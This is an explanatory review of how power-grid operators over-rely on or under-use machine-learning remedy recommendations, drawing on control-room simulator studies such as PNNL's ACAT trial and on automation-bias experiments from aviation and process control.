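# Over-reliance and under-reliance on machine-learning advice in power-grid control-room simulators

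## How grid operators use advice, and the two ways they can misuse it

A power-grid operator, or dispatcher, monitors and controls part of a high-voltage network from a control room. The operator must keep current and voltage within limits, because a line that carries too much current overheats, and voltage that falls too low can collapse across a region. Operators have long used simulation software to predict such problems, but they have mostly worked out the remedies themselves. Machine-learning tools now propose remedies too, such as starting a particular generator or disconnecting some customers. The operator may accept the proposal, change it or ignore it.

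Operators can misuse a machine-learning recommendation by following it when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. They can also reject it, or never consult it, when it would have helped, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse. Little evidence exists on these errors in control rooms, and it is not yet known which one to expect there. Researchers have mostly studied bad advice with students and paid online participants, and no published experiment appears to have given grid operators deliberately wrong machine-learning recommendations. Much of the limited grid evidence comes from control-room simulators, which reproduce a control room's screens and run them on a simulated grid.

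### From a reported violation to a remedy

Many of the problems on an operator's screen have not happened yet. Software runs a contingency analysis, which removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from a model of the grid and lists the limits that each loss would break. Each entry on the list is called a violation, even though the grid may be fine now. The operator then looks for a remedial action, a step that clears the violation before any failure happens.

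*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators' options from inside RTE, the French transmission company. Operators can reconnect lines to reroute power, change how much some plants produce, cut consumption by a few percent or use batteries. They explore these options largely by hand, relying on experience to know where to look, and check their choice in a simulation tool.

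Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, studied operators' conversations during a simulated emergency and built on a model by the psychologist Gary Klein. In that model, an expert thinks of one plausible solution early instead of comparing several options. The expert examines that solution and carries it out while watching for anything that would rule it out. So an experienced operator will often already have an answer in mind when a recommendation arrives.

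*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a 2022 paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, works through an example of an operator handling low voltage on a standard test network. It expresses voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal, or intended, value. The network's operating manual sets the normal range at 0.95 to 1.05. Below 0.92, the operator may use every effective measure short of cutting off customers. Below 0.90, the manual also allows cutting off customers if voltage collapse is possible, and gives the operator 15 minutes to fix the problem.

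In this case, contingency analysis shows that losing the line between the Logan and Sprigg substations would lower voltage to 0.80. The operator traces the cause to a large load at a third substation, Holsto, which has no equipment nearby to hold its voltage up. A series of short questions follows.

| Question | Answer | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Is voltage under 0.92? | Yes | Looks for a remedy |
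| Are there capacitors or reactors nearby, which could shift the voltage when switched? | No | Moves on to generators |
| Are there generators nearby? | The closest is at Glen L | Checks its status |
| Is it running? | No | Asks whether it could run |
| Is it available? | Yes | Requests that it start |
| Is voltage still under 0.92? | Yes | Keeps looking |
| Are there other generators nearby? | No | Considers cutting load |
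| Is load shedding required? | Yes | Cuts load at Holsto |

Disconnecting customers comes last because it is the most drastic step. The operator works through all this in "study mode", a copy of the grid where mistakes have no real consequences, and checks that the solution has not created a new violation elsewhere. The operator coordinates with the other people involved and carries out the actions on the live system only after this check.

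### What a recommendation adds

A machine-learning tool shortens the search by letting the operator start with a proposed answer instead of at the top of the table above. The PNNL researchers worked with a prototype called ACAT, which its developers trained on many simulated grid conditions and the resulting violations. When a new violation occurs, ACAT compares the current pattern of load and generation with known stable states, builds a sequence of actions to reach one of them, and uses a neural network to check whether that sequence would cause further violations. A large monitor then displays the actions and their locations as text.

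Advice becomes more attractive as the grid becomes less predictable. Marot and colleagues point out that familiar solutions may stop working as wind and solar change the power flows, and that existing tools analyse only one snapshot of the grid at a time. An operator can switch a line quickly, but a power station can need hours to start, so someone has to plan ahead. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, emphasises better-informed and faster decisions at critical moments.

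Few such tools have reached working control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first, with the human keeping full control of the decision. Newer research systems use AI agents to run power-flow and contingency studies when asked in ordinary language. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), operators of these systems need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

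Operators still have study mode, which affects what over-reliance can look like on a grid. An operator who tries every recommendation in the study copy should catch one that leaves the violation in place or creates another, at least if the copy matches the real grid. But the operator could still accept a recommendation that fixes the violation in a worse way than necessary, such as cutting off customers while a usable generator stands idle. This is an inference from the procedure, and nobody seems to have measured it.

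A control-room simulator reproduces most of this routine. PNNL's has 16 operator consoles at three desks, facing a wall of 40 monitors, and several people can play the different organisations that share responsibility for a real grid. In the PNNL study, one console stood in for the live control system and the one beside it ran study mode. Greitzer and Podmore saw such rooms as useful for training operators and testing new tools.

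Simulators are very useful for studying reliance because experimenters can deliberately insert a wrong recommendation, called a "seeded error", and see who catches it without endangering anyone's power supply. However, operators may not know the simulated grid. Marot and colleagues say that learning a different system can take an operator months, and operators without that knowledge may treat advice differently from how they would at their own desk.

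### Two errors and four outcomes

The terms for these mistakes come mostly from aviation. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. A commission error is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Suppose a tool proposes a fix for an overloaded line but doesn't flag low voltage two substations away. An operator makes a commission error by carrying out a harmful fix, and an omission error by applying a sound fix but overlooking the low voltage.

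Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Some researchers, including Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, treat the term as a synonym for over-reliance. But an operator can follow a wrong recommendation without automation bias, for example after checking it conscientiously and finding nothing amiss because the grid data are wrong too. On the broad definition, this is still a commission error.

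An experimenter can record whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator followed it. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendation (980) | 686: useful advice taken | 294: under-reliance |
| Wrong recommendation (20) | 8: over-reliance | 12: error caught |

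Each kind of error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

Under-reliance rate = good recommendations rejected ÷ all good recommendations = 294 ÷ 980 = 30%

An omission error fits the table only if experimenters treat the tool's silence as advice that nothing else needs attention. Otherwise they have to count the missed problems separately.

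A utility that wanted to know how its new tool was doing would probably look at neither rate. It would look at overall acceptance, which here is 694 out of 1,000, or 69.4%. Write *w* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *O* for the over-reliance rate and *U* for the under-reliance rate. Then:

Acceptance = (1 − *w*)(1 − *U*) + *wO* = 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.694

Because only 2% of the recommendations were wrong, over-reliance could change the overall acceptance rate by at most two percentage points. The rate would have been 68.6% if the operators had rejected all 20 wrong recommendations and 70.6% if they had followed them all.

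The same ambiguity appears with less accurate tools. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right two times in three and people follow its advice two times in three, their joint accuracy could be 100% if they reject only wrong advice, or 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

Real data from outside the control room show the problem too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all cases, made up of 20.8% where it was right and 9.7% where it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and followed about 61% of the wrong advice. The study shows that one group of people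 can often make both errors with the same tool. Its rates can't be used to predict the behaviour of grid operators, whose training and task are quite different.

### What counts as good advice

Advice on whether a used car is overpriced can be checked against experts' answers, but the PNNL researchers note that there is no single way to mitigate a grid violation. They therefore scored solutions on how long the operator took, how much the operator changed on the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. A recommendation that leaves a violation in place is wrong. One that clears the violation by cutting off customers, when starting a generator would have been enough, is harder to classify as right or wrong.

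Rejecting advice is under-reliance only if the advice was good, and on a strict reading only if the operator then did something worse or slower. An operator who turns down the load-shedding plan and starts the generator has used the tool sensibly. A low usage figure is therefore not enough to establish disuse. This applies to PNNL's own trial, in which the single participant often avoided the recommender.

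Reliance is also hard to measure when the operator and the tool agree. If the operator had already decided to start Glen L before the tool recommended it, the log records the recommendation as followed, though the advice may have changed nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own choice, so reliance is undefined when the two match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise counts over-reliance only when someone decides correctly, sees wrong advice and switches to it.

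Measuring this way requires people to make a decision before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. Some of their formulas divide by the number of cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice, so the results are hard to compare with the two simple rates above. The simple rates are easier to collect in a control room, where making operators answer first would change the job, but they don't separate reliance on the advice from coincidental agreement with it.

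### Trust ratings are not reliance rates

Many studies measure people's trust in a tool, usually with a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude. In PNNL's questionnaire, people rated from one to five how much they agreed with statements about whether the tool was reliable, competent and understandable, and about their faith in it and attachment to it. Reliance is behaviour, and researchers measure it by counting what people do with each piece of advice. Raees and Papangelis note that trust and reliance can differ because someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly.

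In an experiment with 80 undergraduates, Skitka found that students often followed an automated aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. Half of the students did a simulated flight task with the aid, and the experimenters told them that it was fallible but the gauges were always accurate. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students afterwards estimated about 82%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, or close to two thirds.

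Students juggling an unfamiliar task are weak evidence of how often a trained operator would do the same. The students also gave their estimates at the end, after some of them had presumably noticed the aid failing, so the ratings may be lower than their opinion when they obeyed it. Even so, an experimenter with only the ratings would have expected these people to be wary of the aid. Attitude and behaviour did match in PNNL's trial, where trust scores were low and disuse was frequent, but that was one person.

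## The view that operators will follow wrong advice

Skitka's students followed an aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. Some of the people building machine-learning tools for the grid worry that operators will also follow wrong advice. Marot and colleagues, who build such tools at RTE, list over-reliance and deskilling (the gradual loss of a skill after a machine takes over the task) among the pitfalls that could do the most damage in a control room.

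Operators today know the equipment in their area of the grid, and how electricity behaves on it, very well. Marot and colleagues fear that persuasive recommendations would lead operators to depend on the system and slowly lose this knowledge, "with potentially catastrophic consequences when it fails". At first, operators would accept advice they could have questioned, but after some years they might no longer be able to question it.

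Marot and colleagues help explain the worry that operators will follow wrong advice. They borrow from psychology the distinction between fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. In familiar situations, people mostly accept their intuitions with little deliberation. This lets experienced operators decide quickly and well, but it can also make them overconfident and blind to unusual information. Marot and colleagues compare current machine learning to intuition because it matches patterns without understanding causes. If they are right, operators will tend to accept a recommendation as they accept their own intuitions, with little scrutiny.

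They also draw on the "ironies of automation", an influential argument that opens with the example of power grids. The irony is that automation leaves people with the most difficult situations, so they need more skill than before.

Marot and colleagues have no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of an assistant they want to build, but they did not test their warning on operators. It is an analogy with other industries, and the experiments that test it by planting errors in the advice all seem to come from outside the grid.

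### Following a wrong diagnosis in a simulated plant

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a component breaks, which sets off an alarm and starts a timer. The operator must work out which of nine faults has occurred, order the matching repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. They must also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. The task resembles grid control in outline, though not in detail, because both involve an alarm, a hidden cause, a choice of remedy, time pressure and other duties that continue throughout.

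The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who trained on the plant and passed a test on its faults. Fourteen then worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. For some, the aid stopped at the diagnosis, for some it also listed the actions to take, and for some it carried out the actions once the student approved. The experimenters told all 42 that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Checking meant clicking on gauges and history graphs, and two to four readings were enough for most faults.

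The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students who used it, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The rate was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with the version that also carried them out. These differences were not statistically significant, though groups of 14 could only have revealed a very large effect. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard and the aid's wrong advice caused most of the errors.

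Until then, students who used the aid had diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for students without it. They had also found faults faster and reported less workload. An evaluation based only on those 18 faults would have supported using the aid.

Most of the students kept checking the readings. They opened about 93% of the ones they needed throughout the aided part of the experiment. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading necessary to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right.

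### What one earlier failure changes

The students in that experiment had never seen the aid make a mistake. Researchers call the first wrong output after a run of correct ones the first failure, and they treat it separately because people may respond worse to it than to any later one. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) attributes this to surprise, saying that the person does not expect the failure, may not notice it, and may no longer understand the situation well enough to respond.

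Manzey and colleagues tested the effect in their second experiment with 88 engineering students, using only the version of the aid that carried out repairs itself. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

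| Correct diagnoses just before the final, wrong one | Students who had never seen the aid fail | Students who had seen it fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure by the aid cut the students' error rate from about 20% to about 5%. The length of the correct run made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen a failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five. This fits poorly with the common view that each success makes users a little more careless. The students said they trusted the aid more as it kept succeeding, but their errors depended on whether they had ever seen it fail. Still, a run of 20 correct diagnoses in one afternoon is weak evidence about how operators would treat a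 tool that works well in a control room for a year.

The early failure also made students check more for the rest of the session. Those who had seen it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but they kept checking after that.

The error rates vary too much to apply to another setting, such as a utility. The same version of the aid misled 36% of students in the first experiment and 20% of comparable students in the second. In two earlier experiments from the same research group, also on a life-support simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiments, a substantial minority, and sometimes a majority, followed the first wrong diagnosis after brief training.

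### Wrong advice does more harm than missing advice

A tool can also fail by no longer giving advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this failure with wrong advice in another process-control simulation. Participants first completed several trials with an aid that was always right, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, one group lost the aid and another received incorrect advice from it. A control group never had an aid.

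While the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less workload. All three measures got worse when the aid disappeared or gave wrong advice. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, while those whose aid was wrong lost much more accuracy. Earlier comparisons of the two failures were hard to interpret because participants had more reason to expect one than the other. This design removed that problem by making both a surprise.

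Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should show when it is less confident. This suggests that a grid tool such as ACAT should give no recommendation when no known stable state is close to the current one. The operator would lose some time but would not start from a bad answer. However, this inference is drawn from a different kind of plant, and operators may stop consulting a tool that often gives no recommendation.

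Missing advice can also lead to errors. Skitka compared students with and without an automated aid on the same flight events. The students with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked, but they were more likely to miss events that it failed to flag. Skitka concluded that having the aid caused these omission errors, and that general carelessness does not explain them. The same comparison is harder to make for commission errors, because a person without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow. Manzey and colleagues' unaided students offer the closest comparison. They faced the same fault that the aid misdiagnosed, and nearly all of them diagnosed it correctly.

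### Why people follow advice that the data contradict

In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 29 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and 13 of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Most people who warn about automation have this kind of complacency in mind, where checking seems like wasted work because the aid has been right before.

The other 16 had opened everything. To find out what had happened, the experimenters in the second experiment stopped the simulation as soon as a student decided and asked what the student had just looked at. Five students had checked fully and still followed the wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but the gauge they had opened showed a much lower value. The fifth student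 knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It differs from weighing the evidence and wrongly accepting the machine's advice, which seems to have been rare here. The numbers are small, but the distinction matters for control rooms because a log of which screens an operator opened would look the same in both cases. Requiring operators to check every recommendation would probably help those who skip the check, but it might do little for those who look at the evidence without taking it in.

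Checking is also less complete when it takes more work. In the first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. The figure was 91.1% when they had to act on the plant and watch how it responded. On these hardest faults, the students who fell short were those whose aid carried out repairs itself. Most of them looked at the gauges but tended to skip the test actions.

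That detail is relevant to grids because these students were most inclined to skip checks like trying out a recommendation in study mode. But study mode lists the remaining violations explicitly, and operators should be less likely to overlook such a list than a gauge that reads slightly too low. Nobody seems to have measured which of these matters more.

Saving effort can be sensible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how an aid's reliability and task difficulty affect decisions, notes that people often choose to rely on flawed aids to save mental resources for other tasks. An operator with six alarms and one good recommendation may reasonably accept it and move on. But the paper also cites evidence that aids that are right less than about 70 to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than having no aid.

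### Evidence from newer AI tools

Most of these experiments used simple automation with fixed rules. In a review, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Their main example is an experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

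The experiment's results are more mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online participants in the US tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure labelled as the AI's answer, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these answers themselves, without an AI, and had deliberately included errors. Each participant judged ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

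Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They flagged fewer suggestions than the other half, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort therefore made people more willing to accept suggestions, right or wrong, which raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance. Bengio and colleagues report only the increase in over-reliance.

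Attitudes to AI showed a similar pattern. The more sceptical participants missed fewer errors and rejected more correct suggestions, but in their case overall accuracy was higher. This is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, although it may have been too small to matter.

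The kind of error affected how often participants caught it much more than any of the experimental conditions did. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like a typing mistake, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those where the suggested figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see that the figure was wrong. Similarly, a grid operator might immediately spot a recommendation that names the wrong substation but miss one that breaks a subtle operating limit. However, every participant saw AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many would have misread the harder tables without help. Some of the apparent automation bias may just be due to the difficulty of the task.

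Beck and colleagues also tested first impressions, and their result seems to contradict that of Manzey and colleagues. Making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong had no significant effect on how people judged the remaining seven, whereas in AutoCAMS one early failure made students much more careful. A likely reason is the difference in feedback. When an AutoCAMS user orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red. The emissions task, as Beck and colleagues describe it, had no such signal, so someone who accepted three wrong figures could have carried on believing that the AI was accurate. On a grid, the feedback would depend on the error. Operators would soon notice a remedy that fails to clear an overload, but they may never learn that a remedy cut off more customers than necessary.

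### Does expertise protect operators?

The main objection to this evidence is that the participants were not experts. The AutoCAMS students had known their artificial plant for a few days at most, whereas a grid operator has spent years with a real network and might immediately recognise advice that would not work on a particular line. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who run such systems, but they accept that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce habits that develop over months and years.

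The best support for the objection comes from a comparison of studies of AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies in its collection found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, and two more gave experts tasks that weren't part of their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that fitted their role. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly.

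This is a serious point, and grid operators are clearly closer to the second group. But the studies being compared differed in tasks and tools as well as expertise. Experiments on trained professionals in simulators are closer to control-room conditions, and their results are less reassuring.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action.

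Wickens describes a test that resembles the grid problem even more closely. In it, 48 participants with air traffic control experience used a tool that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the tool recommended a manoeuvre that solved the conflict between two aircraft by sending one of them towards a third. A grid tool would make the same kind of mistake if it recommended a remedial action that cleared one overload but created another. The participants resolved fewer conflicts on the tool's first failure than when its advice was right, so their experience didn't fully protect them. The drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, which suggests that some of the failures came from poor information as well as misplaced trust.

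Experienced people don't all keep using a faulty tool. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that does research for the US government, reviewed two experiments in which people could choose whether to use an automated aid. The aid's failure did not reduce the share of undergraduates using it. When the researcher repeated the test with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid throughout the period when it was failing. That is a worrying share for a cockpit, but the rest stopped or switched at some point.

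Two reviews of the wider literature find complacency in both novices and experts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that simple practice does not remove it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, reports that it is more likely with highly reliable systems. These findings show that experts are not immune, but the comparison of AI studies suggests that they may be less easily misled than students.

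So some trained grid operators would probably follow a wrong recommendation, especially the first one they see, but probably less often than the students did. How much less often is unknown. Experiments have given grid operators false data, but these experiments don't test whether operators follow wrong advice, because bad data can mislead an operator who never looks at a recommendation.

Expertise may also not last. According to the RTE warning, operators will lose the skill that protects them in the long term, and there is a little evidence for this from other fields. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after some months of working with it. At the end of the first AutoCAMS experiment, the students went back to working alone. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at controlling the plant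 by hand than at the start, while the other aided students had improved. None of the groups got worse at diagnosing faults, although a few hours is a very short time to lose a skill.

Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to maintain operators' skills. That training might also include a few wrong recommendations, since in the second AutoCAMS experiment, seeing one failure protected students more than the explicit warning they had all received. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI.

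## The view that operators will ignore good advice

The RTE warning concerns operators who come to depend on a tool after years of use. Researchers at PNNL, the laboratory that built ACAT, have worried more that operators will use such tools too little. They expect operators to distrust a new recommender and fall back on their manuals and experience, and so ignore correct advice.

### Why operators might leave a tool alone

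*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that control-room staff have traditionally hesitated to accept new tools. It draws on decades of control-room experience to list what staff expect of a tool. The tool must solve a problem they actually have, give accurate and unambiguous results, present them clearly and work around the clock, and staff must be able to take over by hand if it fails. Testing a tool to that standard can take many years, and most machine-learning methods proposed for power grids have never been used on a real grid.

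A new tool also takes up the operator's attention. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and the operator has to analyse several situations while talking to colleagues and neighbouring companies. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that extra displays can overload people at such moments, and that false alarms make the overload worse. In their example, contingency analysis warns about a loss that turns out to be harmless, so the operator disables that contingency in the tool and would then miss a genuine warning about the same equipment.

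*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) traces some of the distrust to operators' backgrounds. Power engineers often have advanced degrees and tend to like new methods. Operators in the United States have generally come from field crews, or from running reactors and power systems on military ships. They base decisions on past experience, procedures and conversation with other people, and the report describes them as "skeptical of new technology". PNNL researcher Tianzhixi Yin said in a news article (PNNL, 2023) that many operators "simply don't trust ML" because they have experience that machine learning can't acquire. The article was about an algorithm that judged whether a generator was malfunctioning and was right about 85% of the time, so hesitating to act on its advice may be reasonable.

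These are the impressions of people who work closely with operators, not counts of how often operators reject good advice. Operators don't seem averse to software in general, since the 2024 report notes that they depend heavily on contingency analysis and other simulations to supplement their own mental picture. It adds that they can usually tell which way an action will push the grid, but may struggle to estimate by how much when conditions are unusual. A good recommender would presumably help most in those conditions, so ignoring it then would do the most harm.

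Some of the reluctance comes from companies. In North America, a tool that feeds the mandatory real-time assessments of the grid falls under reliability rules, and a transmission company may have to report itself if the tool is down for more than 30 minutes. That gives the company a reason not to install the tool, whatever its operators think of it.

Cassiadoro and colleagues do not treat distrust as permanent either. They call it "even worse" when operators come to trust a tool and its errors then lead to costly, unnecessary action. The fear at RTE is similar. The two groups seem to disagree more about which stage of a tool's life to worry about than about operators.

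### One engineer and an early prototype

PNNL's researchers tested their expectation by watching one person use ACAT in a control-room simulator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports the main results, and *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about the participant.

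The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. He had never used ACAT, the test grid or its operating manual. The researchers recruited only one person because the pandemic had made operators hard to recruit and each participant had to give up parts of three days.

ACAT was far from ready for a control room. The researchers rated it at level three on a nine-point scale of technological maturity, meaning it had shown some core ability but had not yet been shown to work in a realistic setting. Its developers trained it on one model grid with a fixed layout, and only on the loss of lines and transformers. A real grid's layout changes constantly as equipment goes in and out of service. The experiment tested how one expert treated an early prototype, so a poor result for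 ACAT is little evidence of how operators would treat a mature tool.

The grid was the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The engineer spent the first day learning the grid, the manual and the software, then worked through seven scenarios over the remaining sessions. In each, he had to find the violation, work out a remedy and carry it out on the console that stood in for the live system.

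He solved every scenario at least once with ACAT and once without it, never on the same day, and repeated three of them without it. He could ignore ACAT's advice. After each run he filled in questionnaires on trust and workload and gave a short interview, while a chest harness recorded his heartbeat.

Power engineers had graded the scenarios by difficulty. In two of the three easy scenarios, demand was low and losing a line pushed voltage too high. In the third, losing a line overloaded others. The medium scenarios involved overloads or a risk of voltage collapse. In the hard one, the grid was possibly one failure away from a total blackout, and the contingency analysis software could not compute a solution. The engineer could rely only on the procedures and, in one of the two runs, ACAT.

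### Completion times

The researchers measured time from the moment they introduced the problem until the engineer had carried out his plan. The table gives the results in seconds.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Without ACAT, first run | Without ACAT, repeat | With ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, North region | Easy | 591 | 194 | 0 |
| High voltage, West region | Easy | 462 | 190 | 103 |
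| Loss of Tannrs–Sorens line | Easy | 417 | – | 630 |
| Loss of Kanawh–Cabinc transformer | Medium | 468 | 150 | 918 |
| Loss of Eastli–Muskng line | Medium | 605 | – | 721 |
| Loss of Olive transformer | Medium | 289 | – | 148 |
| Near-blackout | Hard | 560 | – | 746 |

The engineer was slower with ACAT than in his first run without it in four scenarios and faster in three, but two of the three faster times are doubtful. He solved the North scenario from memory, so its time is zero. In the West scenario, his changes to the grid scored exactly the same with ACAT as in his repeat run without it, so he probably entered the same solution both times.

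The Olive scenario is the only one where memory can't explain the faster run, because he did it with ACAT first. But he also left the grid in a worse state on that run.

The averages depend heavily on the North scenario. Across all seven scenarios, he averaged 485 seconds on his first runs without ACAT and 467 with it. Excluding the North scenario, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it, which makes the tool look like a hindrance.

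The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between groups are larger than the scatter within them would produce. For ACAT, p was 0.69, so a difference at least this large would turn up 69% of the time if the tool had no effect on speed. Difficulty came closer to significance, at p = 0.06. The test assumes that the runs are independent, but they all came from one man who was still learning the grid. Its degrees of freedom also imply 18 runs, but the researchers list times for only 17.

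So the experiment does not establish whether ACAT slowed him down. The 918 seconds in the Kanawh–Cabinc scenario still stand out, because he had already solved that problem once without help. This time is slightly over the 15 minutes the manual allows for fixing the most serious violations, though the researchers do not report that this limit applied there.

### The quality of his solutions

The researchers also scored his actions and their effect on the grid. The action penalty combines discrete steps, such as switching a capacitor or starting a generator, with the total change in generation. A lower score is better, because changing generation costs money and switching high-voltage equipment carries some risk of breaking it. The system penalty adds up how far the grid remains outside its limits, so zero means he cleared every violation. The table shows the scores on the live console, using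 the first run without ACAT.

| Scenario | Action penalty without ACAT | Action penalty with ACAT | System penalty without ACAT | System penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, North region | 2.29 | 1.20 | 112.69 | 8.41 |
| High voltage, West region | 77.09 | 295.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of Tannrs–Sorens line | 567.80 | 491.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of Kanawh–Cabinc transformer | 368.93 | 182.30 | 0 | 0 |
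| Loss of Eastli–Muskng line | 447.54 | 592.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of Olive transformer | 203.43 | 370.45 | 45.63 | 78.99 |
| Near-blackout | 565.31 | 876.23 | 0.88 | 0 |

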